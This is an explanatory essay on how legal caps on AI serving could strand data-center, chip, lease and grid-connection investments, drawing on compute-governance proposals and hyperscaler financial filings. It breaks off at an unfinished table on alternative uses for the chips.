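# Stranded data centers and AI chips under a binding limit on AI serving

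## What is a binding AI serving limit, and when is an investment stranded by it?

An AI serving limit is a legal cap on how much work artificial-intelligence models may do for their users, or a legal restriction on which models may do it. A limit is binding if it is lower than the amount companies would serve without it. Equipment they bought to serve the larger amount may then earn less than it would have, and the lost value is stranded. No government has put a cap on the total amount of AI work into force, but the question matters financially because technology companies and their lenders have committed trillions of dollars to data centers, chips and power supplies on the forecast that AI use will keep growing.

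### Serving, and who owns the machines

A company trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model does well on a large body of examples. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Unlike a training run, serving continues for as long as customers want it. The industry measures it in tokens, which are fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word.

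Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis of the world's serving capacity, divides serving into two stages. During prefill, the chips process the user's entire input at once, and their arithmetic speed determines how long this takes. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time. Each token requires reading the model's weights from memory again, so memory speed determines how fast decoding runs, and much of the arithmetic capacity sits idle. Under a law that counted arithmetic, a fully occupied data center would therefore appear partly unused.

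Large-scale training and serving both run on accelerators, chips made for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a spectrum of logic chips from general-purpose processors to circuits customized for particular jobs. Accelerators are well away from the general-purpose end, which limits what else their owners can use them for.

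The largest owners are the hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are specialist firms that rent out accelerators and rely heavily on debt. Either kind of company may put a project into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns that one project and borrows against it. An SPV whose only asset is a data center has no other income if the data center must sit idle, whereas Amazon would still have income from its retail business.

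### Limits on one system and limits on the total

Proposals to restrict AI by law usually count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a model performs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, which measures the size of a finished job such as one training run, from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a machine. Serving has no natural end, so a limit on it has to be a rate, or an amount per day or year.

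Two proposals contain such a rate. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, would forbid any AI system to produce its outputs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, is a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the thresholds in several proposals, lists that plan's limit as 10^19 FLOP per second.

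Nvidia's H100 accelerator is the usual unit for converting these numbers into hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates it at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 10^15. At that speed, Aguirre's limit equals about 100,000 H100s and Miotti's about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts.

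The conversion between operations per second and number of chips is approximate. Epoch AI lists a rack of 72 newer Nvidia GB200 chips at 720 × 10^15 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, or 10^16 per chip. If the law counted a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, 10,000 of these chips would reach Aguirre's limit. Chips also run slower than their rated speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real serving tests, even the stages that depend on arithmetic ran at about 65 percent of the rated speed. Aguirre accepts that as hardware gets faster, any fixed limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters.

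It matters much more to investors that both numbers apply to a single system or cluster, and that neither limits how much a country may serve in total. Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have changed a given output. One customer's conversation does not alter another's, so on a strict reading the two count separately, although Aguirre approximates the count with the speed of the cluster that does the serving. Ordinary serving fits under the limit on either reading. Epoch AI models a system with a trillion weights on one 72-chip rack, which comes to about 7 percent of Miotti's limit and less than 1 percent of Aguirre's. A company that needs more capacity runs more copies, which don't need to communicate with each other.

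Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, that stock would make up about 200 systems at Aguirre's limit or 2,000 at Miotti's, and all of them could lawfully run day and night. Such a rule would remove the advantage of joining several hundred thousand chips into one machine, and it might also restrict large teams of AI agents whose outputs feed into one another. But it would leave most of the income from serving intact, and Aguirre expects an enormous AI hardware industry to survive.

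An aggregate cap, which limits the total that a country or the world may serve, is a different instrument, though the field's terminology tends to obscure the difference. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* uses "cap" to mean a ban on developing any AI system above a set amount of computation. The "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues is aimed at training runs. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government by the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, would require a license for data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s. The license carries duties to track hardware and identify customers but sets no quota. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* covers legal thresholds in the European Union and in a US order since revoked. These thresholds concern training, and crossing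 one triggers reporting or evaluation.

For someone who already owns a finished data center, a ban on building new ones is close to the opposite of a serving limit, since it keeps competitors out and leaves the owner's machines running. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, oppose such a ban in the United States, partly because existing sites could run increasingly powerful models as algorithms improve.

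The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would strictly limit training without capping serving. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than several models already in use in 2025 took to train, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, would have to be in a monitored facility, but the chips could still serve models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using models made before the agreement, including those above the training cap.

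Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures", but that governments must control serving as well as training if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. MIRI judged that the leading models at the time of writing were not yet that dangerous. The safety case for a serving limit therefore depends heavily on whether later models are.

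Owners could still lose money under the MIRI draft. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would switch off hardware whose use they could not verify. Demand might also grow more slowly if no better models arrived. But a loss from weaker demand under a training cap differs from a loss under a law that forbids owners to meet existing demand.

A regulator that wanted to cap total inference would need a way to measure it. Aguirre describes one possible design, in which a chip performs a licensed amount of inference and then stops until it receives new permission. Aguirre offers this as a general tool of control, but a government could use it to cap the total by fixing the sum of all licenses.

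### A freeze, a cut and a model ban

Three simple cases cover much of the range of possible limits. A freeze would hold AI serving at today's level, a cut would halve it, and a model ban would withdraw the most capable models without capping total use of the rest.

Whether each limit binds depends on demand and existing capacity. Suppose that a country's data centers can serve 100 units a day and that customers want exactly 100. Owners have more chips on order, and capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, the worldwide trend that Epoch AI estimates. Demand at current prices grows about tenfold a year, in line with rough proxies that Epoch AI calls highly uncertain. If the most capable models account for 60 percent of use and customers would shift three quarters of that use to permitted models, the model ban reduces demand by 15 percent.

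| Situation | Capacity | Demand | Served with no limit | Served under a freeze | Served under a cut | Served under a model ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of enactment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| A year later, strong demand | 340 | 1,000 | 340 | 100 | 50 | 340 |
| A year later, weak demand | 340 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 68 |

The freeze has no effect on the day it becomes law. A year later, if demand has stayed strong, it prevents owners from selling 240 of the 340 units they could have sold. The cut binds immediately and in every row. The effect of the model ban is less predictable. It idles some chips on the first day but none in the strong year, when the remaining demand of 850 still exceeds capacity. Even then, customers lose the models they prefer, and owners may have to accept lower prices.

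In the weak year the freeze does not bind. Owners have 260 units of idle capacity, and some owners are probably going bankrupt, but they would be in the same position without the law.

Legislators would also have to choose whether to count tokens or operations, a choice the table does not show. Under a freeze on tokens, better software lets fewer chips produce the permitted amount each year, so chips that were in use when the freeze began gradually fall idle. Under a freeze on operations, the same improvement gives customers more tokens from the permitted computation, and the chips can stay in use. Chip owners would therefore much prefer a freeze on operations. A regulator worried about what AI does in the world, rather than how much hardware it uses, might well prefer to count tokens.

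### When a loss counts as stranding

The term "stranded asset" owes much of its present use to climate finance, where the standard example is a coal plant that closes decades early because of a carbon policy. Ben Caldecott and co-authors, in a 2013 Oxford study of agriculture, defined stranded assets as those that suffer unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations or conversion into liabilities. Their definition covers any cause, including new technology and changing tastes. To judge the effect of a serving limit one needs a narrower measure, which leaves out every loss that would have happened anyway:

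Stranded value = present value of the asset's future earnings without the limit − present value of its future earnings with the limit

Earnings here means revenue minus running costs, plus the asset's resale price. Present value is what those future earnings are worth today, discounted for delay and risk.

Suppose a data center cost $10 billion to build, and its future earnings were worth $12 billion before the law but are worth $5 billion under a cut. The stranded value is the $7 billion difference. This is less than the construction cost because the site still earns something, and more than the $5 billion gap between cost and remaining value because the cut also removed $2 billion of expected profit.

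Now suppose that demand had already fallen and the site was worth only $6 billion just before the law. The same cut again leaves it worth $5 billion, so the law strands $1 billion. The owner is still $5 billion short of what the building cost, but $4 billion of that shortfall comes from the earlier fall in demand.

Whether the limit has stranded an investment therefore depends on the figure for the world without the limit, which nobody can observe once the limit exists. An owner who hopes for compensation has an incentive to assume tenfold growth in demand, while a finance ministry would rather assume the weak year. The no-limit figure should also account for how quickly accelerators lose value as newer ones come out, since this ordinary ageing is neither unanticipated nor premature.

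An estimate of stranded investment should separate money already spent from money only promised. Suppose the owner of the same project has spent $6 billion when the cap arrives and needs another $4 billion to finish. Without the cap, continuing would have been worth $8 billion, which is the $12 billion of earnings less the $4 billion still to pay. If the finished site would be worth $5 billion under the cap, the owner should finish it, because that gains $1 billion and limits the loss from the cap to $7 billion. If the site would be worth only $3 billion, the owner should stop. The loss is then $8 billion, less whatever the land, grid connection and chips sell for, plus any cancellation fees. Finishing that site would bring the loss to $9 billion. Announced spending plans are therefore a poor guide to what a cap could strand, since companies can withhold much of the money unless their contracts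 forbid it.

The stranded value can even be negative. In the table's strong year, customers want 1,000 units but a freeze allows only 100, so they would bid up the price of permitted serving. An owner permitted to run at full load could earn more than before the law, while an owner with identical chips and no permission would earn nothing.

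## How much capital has been committed on the forecast of AI demand?

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to pay more than $3 trillion in coming years for data centers, equipment, energy and some unrelated items, according to a Bloomberg count relayed by IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The total consists of about $1.3 trillion in rent on buildings the companies do not yet occupy and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. The companies also spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on their own property.

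### What the largest companies have spent and promised

Capital spending is what a company pays in a year for assets that last, such as buildings and servers. A lease signed but not begun is an agreement to rent a site that is not ready for use. Until a company can use the site, it generally records no debt for the lease and reports the future rent only in the notes to its accounts. Purchase commitments are orders for chips, memory, electricity or another firm's cloud capacity.

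| Company | Capital spending planned in August 2025 | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Leases signed but not begun | Purchase commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $85bn | about $200bn | $130.5bn | $924.4bn |
| Meta | $66–72bn | $130–145bn | $355.7bn | $454.5bn |
| Amazon | $100bn | $220bn | $137.2bn | part of about $520bn |
| Microsoft | about $100bn | about $170bn | $329.1bn | part of about $520bn |
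| Oracle | – | – | $260bn | part of about $520bn |

The earlier spending plans come from News Sniffer's *Big tech has spent $155bn on AI this year*, an archived newspaper article. They cover 2025, except Microsoft's, which covers AI spending in its fiscal year to June 2026. For 2026, the sources are Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, for Alphabet; The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, for Amazon; the second-quarter results of Meta (2026); and 陆 (2026), *微软最新财报出炉*, for Microsoft.

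Alphabet's and Meta's commitments are as of the end of September. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) takes Alphabet's figure from its quarterly filing, and *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (金融界, 2026) takes Meta's from its own. The other three lease figures are a few months older and come from a count Reuters made in early August, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). The $520 billion is Bloomberg's $1.9 trillion minus Alphabet's and Meta's shares.

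The largest companies spent $405 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs figures in SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*. Goldman expected about $750 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027. Alphabet alone plans to spend $300 billion in 2027.

Some of the money already spent has yet to earn anything. In its filing for the second quarter, Alphabet (2026) valued its property and equipment at $321.2 billion after depreciation. Of that, $122.8 billion, or 38 percent, was for assets not yet in service. Not all of these assets are data centers, but the figure gives an idea of how much finished or half-finished equipment a sudden freeze could strand before it is ever used.

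Commitments have grown even faster than spending. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025 (Lichtenberg, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*, 2026). The total had passed $700 billion by March, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026), and Reuters put it at $1.09 trillion in August. Meta's purchase commitments nearly doubled in six months from the $237.7 billion reported in its March filing (SEC, *Commitments and Contingencies*, 2026). Alphabet's rose from $332 billion to $811 billion in one quarter. A limit on AI serving enacted in January 2026 would therefore have affected much smaller commitments than one enacted that December.

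Payment dates matter too, since a company has more time to renegotiate an order for 2030 than one for next year. About $121.4 billion of Meta's contracts falls due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier. Alphabet had $200.7 billion of short-term obligations at the end of June, and expected to fulfil most of its long-term supply agreements by 2030. Its energy contracts run as late as 2054. They generally include substantial termination fees and take-or-pay terms, under which the buyer pays for a minimum quantity of power whether or not it uses it.

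### Why the totals should not be added up

In August, the investment bank Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of leases not yet begun at the five hyperscalers, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. It also counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five companies and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Bloomberg's later total excludes the chipmakers. The two counts cover largely the same contracts at different dates, so adding them would count most of the money twice.

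The amount of capital committed depends on what counts as a commitment. At the end of June, Alphabet had $707.0 billion of commitments under contracts with more than a year to run, the figure Morgan Stanley used. Its wider total, which includes open purchase orders, was $811.0 billion.

Including the chipmakers creates a further overlap. Suppose Meta orders $10 billion of servers from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of memory and other parts to build them. Adding the two companies' commitments gives $13 billion, but Meta will pay only $10 billion, and Nvidia will pay its suppliers out of that. If a serving limit led Meta to cancel, the loss might fall on Meta, Nvidia or the memory maker, but the same servers would not be lost twice.

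The same thing can happen among cloud companies. According to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, Meta's purchase commitments are mostly for technical infrastructure and for cloud capacity from other firms. If one of those firms is also in the ledger, its chip orders may cover the capacity Meta has agreed to rent. Meta's widely reported total of $825 billion includes up to $14.7 billion of cloud purchases that will shrink if the provider resells the capacity.

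Capital spending and purchase commitments overlap, because a server that Alphabet has on order is a commitment today and becomes capital spending on delivery. Part of the $300 billion that Alphabet plans to spend in 2027 will therefore pay for commitments already in the table.

Other items in the counts have little to do with AI, and none of the counts separates them out. Meta's commitments include virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licenses for content. Reuters cautions that Amazon's leases also cover warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles.

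The totals also omit large commitments. Bloomberg's excludes existing debt and leases already in force; Morgan Stanley put the debt and lease obligations on its seven companies' balance sheets at $770 billion. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion to back other companies' data centers and power equipment, but will owe it only if those companies default. Neither total includes neoclouds or private AI developers. So $3 trillion overstates AI spending by these five companies, but the whole industry could have more than that at stake.

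### What the promised rent is worth today

Lease totals overstate the cost in today's money because they add up payments due many years apart. Alphabet's leases that have not yet begun have terms of one to 26 years, and some of Meta's run for 30. A dollar of rent due in 2050 costs the tenant far less today than a dollar due next month, because the tenant can invest the money in the meantime.

For equal payments at the end of each year, the present value is:

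Present value = (annual payment ÷ r) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^n)

Here r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years. Spreading $1.1 trillion evenly over 15 years gives an annual payment of $73.3 billion. At 7 percent, the formula multiplies that payment by 9.11, which gives a present value of about $670 billion, or 61 percent of the $1.1 trillion.

| How the $1.1 trillion falls due | Discount rate | Worth today |
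|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 15 years | 3.8% | about $830bn |
| Evenly over 15 years | 7% | about $670bn |
| Evenly over 15 years, starting two years later | 7% | about $580bn |
| Evenly over 30 years | 7% | about $455bn |

The lowest rate in the table is the average that Alphabet applied to its own operating leases in June. It suits a tenant that is almost certain to pay. Someone valuing rent from a weaker tenant would use a higher rate, because that tenant might not pay. The delayed start is probably more realistic, because these leases are for buildings that are not ready. Oracle's leases begin between its fiscal years 2027 and 2029 and generally run for 15 to 19 years.

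Purchase commitments need a smaller discount than leases because most of them fall due sooner. At a 7 percent discount rate, a bill payable in three years is worth 82 percent of its face value today. In present value, the $1.9 trillion of purchases is therefore considerably larger relative to the $1.3 trillion of leases than it is at face value.

### How much of the computing is serving

A serving limit would directly idle only the equipment that runs models for users. The companies that own this equipment also use their machines to train new models, run experiments, rank advertisements, and store files or host websites for cloud customers. Their accounts group equipment by type and lifetime, so outsiders cannot tell from those categories what share is used for serving.

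The accounts give some indication of how much of the spending is for AI. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, as 陆 reported, and about three quarters of it went to assets with short lives, mainly GPUs and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. CPUs support accelerators but also do conventional cloud work, so even this category is not purely AI. Servers and network equipment made up about 60 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure by original cost, but that figure doesn't separate servers used to train Gemini from those used to deliver email.

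Alphabet's managers said on their second-quarter call that computing power goes first to developing frontier AI and then to the main products in Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This suggests that serving is not simply the default use of every new chip. The share of capacity that goes to each use cannot be inferred from this order, since frontier development could take a tenth of the total or most of it.

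Customers' bills also do not separate training from serving. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). If all of that were for Microsoft's Azure cloud, it would be about 30 percent of the $33.2 billion of Azure revenue in Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). OpenAI both trains and serves models, and the payment does not show how it divides the machines between the two.

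The serving share also depends on what counts as serving. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training, a model produces many trial answers and receives a score for each. The chips do much the same work as in serving, but no user sees the answers. The same is true when a company's own AI agents write its code. Legislators would have to decide whether either activity counts toward the limit.

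I would not put much weight on any single percentage for serving's share of spending. The four companies with 2026 spending plans in the table expect to spend $720–735 billion in total. If 30 percent of that were for serving, a limit would directly affect roughly $220 billion; at 70 percent, it would affect more than $500 billion. Both shares are illustrations rather than estimates, and the published figures are compatible with either.

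The share of computing used for serving also understates how much depends on it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their income by serving models, and training a model brings in nothing until a company serves it. A cap on serving could therefore reduce the revenue meant to pay for training clusters, even if the law left every cluster running. The size of the reduction would depend on how much the cap raised prices.

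### How a forecast turns into a building

Several contracts usually separate data center construction from the people who use chatbots. An AI developer forecasts how much computing it will need and signs an agreement with a cloud company for several years of capacity. The cloud company adds the agreement to its backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. With a large backlog to show investors, it orders chips and signs data center leases. The landlord borrows against the lease to build the data center, and suppliers may borrow against the orders.

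Morgan Stanley's analysts stress that the cloud company's promise to pay is enough for lenders because the company has a strong credit rating, so developers can build before it has paid anything or recorded a debt. One forecast can thus support borrowing by several firms at once. In the United States, spending on data-center buildings, excluding the servers inside, reached a yearly pace of $85 billion, up 73 percent in a year (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

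Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, 73 percent more than a year earlier, and Alphabet's was $567.7 billion. Taken at face value, these backlogs are good evidence of demand, since customers have signed contracts for the capacity.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of an estimated $2 trillion in contract backlogs at the major cloud companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Both are still private companies that depend on outside funding to sign such deals, and some of that funding comes from their suppliers. Microsoft, for example, holds a stake in OpenAI. A contract with a customer that the supplier has helped finance is weaker evidence of demand than one with an unconnected buyer, although the customer may well be able to pay.

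If the two developers' $1 trillion of contracts ran evenly over six years, they would owe about $167 billion a year, more than four times what OpenAI now pays Microsoft on an annual basis. If computing took 60 percent of their revenue, they would need to earn about $280 billion a year between them. The six years and the 60 percent are assumptions, and a longer schedule or new investment would lower the amount they must earn from customers. But a freeze on serving at today's level would curb the growth on which these contracts depend.

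Oracle is the most exposed of the five, by Reuters' figures. Its commitments on leases that have not yet begun are nearly seven times the lease liabilities it has already recorded, and the company has warned that the length and pricing of its leases may not match its contracts with customers. A company that signs a 15-year lease backed by a much shorter customer contract is forecasting both that the customer will pay and that someone will want the building when the contract ends.

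Alphabet added a warning about excess capacity to its risk factors, the list of dangers that a listed US company must disclose. If the parties to its large AI contracts failed to perform, or the industry ran into difficulty, Alphabet might "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". In the same section, Alphabet lists new regulatory requirements as a possible source of liabilities, but it doesn't connect them to excess capacity. A binding limit on AI serving would be a regulatory requirement that creates excess capacity at many companies on the same day.

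### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of spending have so far been too low. In February, Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By late July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the figure for 2026 at $745 billion, 15 percent higher. Meta raised its own forecast for 2026 from $115–135 billion, published with its 2025 results (Meta, 2026), to $130–145 billion by the summer.

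This record is weaker evidence of demand than it may seem, because companies decide their own capital spending. When Meta spends more than it planned, that shows that Meta changed its mind, or perhaps that memory chips became more expensive, but it doesn't show that users will pay for the result.

Sales are a better test, and recent ones have been strong. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Azure's grew 48 percent. Alphabet has also rented capacity from other companies to serve large customers, at a higher cost in the short run, which it would be unlikely to do if its own machines were idle. But Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $9.1 billion in the quarter, and its shares fell more than 11 percent after the results. Investors worried about slow growth in Search as well as the cost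 of building.

*Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that the build-out would require $2 trillion in yearly AI revenue by 2030. Azure and Google Cloud together now have annualized revenue of about $255 billion. Growing from there to $2 trillion in four years would require increases of about 67 percent a year, close to the two businesses' combined growth of roughly 70 percent over the past year.

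The comparison is rough. It includes too much, because much of what Azure and Google Cloud sell is ordinary computing, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a cost that OpenAI must recover from its own customers. It also leaves out many other companies that sell AI. Still, it indicates that owners are betting that one of the fastest expansions any large industry has seen will continue at the same rate for another four years.

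Companies have been selling new capacity about as fast as they could open it, so a government estimating what a limit would strand can reasonably assume that, without the limit, demand would keep growing strongly for a year or two. The sales record gives much less support to forecasts for the later years of a 15-year lease. An owner who claimed compensation for lost earnings in 2038 would be relying on an untested forecast.

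## Which parts of a data center would keep their value?

A data center's building and grid connection can stay useful for decades, but they make up only about a third of its cost. The rest goes into computing equipment that ages within a few years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a new 200-megawatt campus for AI training at $8.2 billion, with $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for substations and other power works, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. According to a companion lecture, *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), GPU servers account for 70 percent of the equipment cost, networking for 15 percent, and storage, ordinary processors and racks for the remaining 15 percent.

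| Part of the campus | Cost | Share of total | Useful life | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | $3.9bn | 48% | 4–6 years | Developers training models, some scientists |
| Networking, storage, ordinary processors, racks | $1.7bn | 20% | about 5–6 years | Ordinary cloud customers, in part |
| Building and cooling | $2.2bn | 27% | about 25–40 years | Other data-center tenants, after a refit |
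| Power works | $0.4bn | 5% | 30–35 years | Almost any large electricity user |

The useful lives of the GPU servers and power equipment come from Van Nieuwerburgh's lecture, and the other two are typical of company accounts. Neither work includes a separate price for the land.

### Accelerators

A company depreciates a server by spreading its cost over the years the company expects to use it. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened that period to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened it from six years to five for part of its fleet because AI hardware was improving quickly. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave's loan terms used a six-year period and assumed no resale value at the end.

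Michael Burry, an investor who profited from the 2008 collapse of US mortgages, thinks the depreciation periods are too long. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports his estimate that the big technology companies will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. On the campus above, depreciating $3.9 billion of GPU servers over six years costs $650 million a year, while depreciating them over three costs $1.3 billion a year. After three years, the accounts show $1.95 billion of remaining value on the six-year schedule and none on the three-year schedule.

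Rental prices so far are evidence against Burry's view. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, and by late November 2026 renting one cost about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. CoreWeave's chief executive said that prices for its H100s and older A100s had risen 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. At $3.11 an hour, an H100 rented out all year brings in about $27,000 before the cost of power, housing and staff. The MIRI treaty draft prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each, so a chip with a four-year-old design can gross most of its purchase price in one year.

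H100 rental prices are less firm than they look. In mid-October EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised rate of $3.53, almost 30 percent above the index of actual transactions. Rents also remain below their level of September 2024. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the rise in rents to a shortage of newer chips, which sends companies back to the H100. The financial site ZeroHedge suspects that lenders are lending less against chips, so firms that would have bought them have to rent. If the shortage is the main cause, a cut in serving would end the shortage at once, because owners of idle chips would all be looking for renters.

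Resale prices are lower than the rents would suggest. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (Standard Mobile Company, 2026), a hardware trader's market note, put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, against $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the chip lost about 70 percent of its price in three years. Depreciated evenly over six years, it would have lost only half. One trader's prices are thin evidence, but a gap makes sense because rent covers a working machine with power, cooling and a maintenance crew, while the buyer of a used chip gets only the hardware. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that about 9 percent of data-center GPUs fail each year and that a cluster's value depends heavily on the staff who know its faults.

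Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors already value Nvidia's chips at less than Nvidia does. Lenders can usually take over the collateral if a borrower fails. Under a $5 billion loan to the AI developer xAI that McNulty describes, they may take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it to other AI companies. This protects them if xAI alone fails, but much less if a law has left every other AI company with spare chips too.

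*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a firm that sells price data, makes the best case that old accelerators would keep their value. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run them. Ornn calculates that running one such model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, costs 12 cents per million tokens on a rented A100 at full use, against 27 cents on an H100. Between March and September 2026 the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though providers listed 13 percent more of them.

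Ornn estimates that the rate for a five-year A100 rental would be 80 percent of the one-month rate, although the design would be more than 11 years old by the end. For the H100, it estimates 60 percent. No one has committed to trade at these rates, and Ornn says the estimates hold only if owners remain free to run suitable work on the chips, which a freeze or a cut would restrict. A model ban would hurt old chips less and might help them, since open-weight models mostly trail the best closed ones and would gain customers if those disappeared. Under a cut, owners would switch off older chips first because they need more electricity per token.

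How much value a limit on AI serving would strand depends partly on how fast accelerators depreciate, which is disputed. If Burry is right, a three-year-old accelerator will earn little more anyway, so a law that idles it would destroy little value. But if 2026 rents are a fair guide, the same law would cost the owner several years of income.

### The building

Racks in data centers for ordinary business computing draw 5 to 10 kilowatts each, and cold air is enough to cool them. Air cooling stops being enough at about 10 to 15 kilowatts per rack. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so it needs pipes that carry liquid to plates on the chips.

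An AI data center is a poor fit for ordinary tenants because their racks use much less power. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has 200 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 racks at 100 kilowatts each. If the owner put an ordinary rack, which draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, in place of each of those, the tenants would use only 10 to 20 megawatts. At least 90 percent of the power and cooling capacity would go unused, and the owner would still have to install air cooling for the ordinary racks. Electrical and cooling equipment accounts for so much of the cost of a data center that builders price them by capacity, at about $11 million per megawatt. Using all the power would take 10 to 20 times as many ordinary racks, and the halls don't have room for them.

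Another AI company would be a much better replacement tenant, but under a cut in total serving, the other AI companies would be giving up space too. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the property industry is confident that "compute is compute", so that if one tenant disappears, many others will want the space. That is reasonable if a single company fails, since vacancy is at a record low. It also holds under a model ban that leaves total serving uncapped.

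A data center would also lose value while its owner waited for the law to change. Nvidia's next generation of racks will draw 130 to 250 kilowatts or more each, which is more than many current liquid-cooled halls can handle. A hall that stood empty for five years would probably need new cooling before it could house the machines of that time, even though its walls and roof would last for decades more.

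### Land and the grid connection

The campus's scarcest asset may be its permission to draw 200 megawatts, since Van Nieuwerburgh puts the average wait for a grid connection at four years. Transformers and substations last for decades and work the same whatever the customer uses the electricity for.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs $543 million for a 100-megawatt US data center with a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling that for a 200-megawatt site gives about $1.1 billion, so a connection that saves a buyer a year of waiting could be worth more than twice what the power works cost to build.

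That premium comes from AI revenue, though. In the model, a month's delay matters because a 100-megawatt site full of new chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Under a national freeze or cut, nobody would pay that premium to open a new AI site sooner. The connection would still be worth what a factory, a conventional cloud company or a battery operator would pay to skip the queue, but that is probably far less. There are also fewer such buyers than the queue suggests. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data-center requests for power disappear when the developers have to pay.

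A site's resale value also depends on its location. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that developers increasingly put training sites wherever power is available, often far from established markets. A connected site near a city has many possible buyers, but one in a remote county may have only another data-center company, and the land around it may fall back to farmland prices.

The power works and land are likely to keep the largest share of their value, but they make up a small share of the cost. Even if the power works on this campus kept their full value, that would preserve only 5 percent of what the campus cost.

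### Other work for the chips

An owner who may not serve more users could try to put the chips to another use or move them to another country.

| Route | Freeze | Cut | Model ban |
|---|---|---|---|
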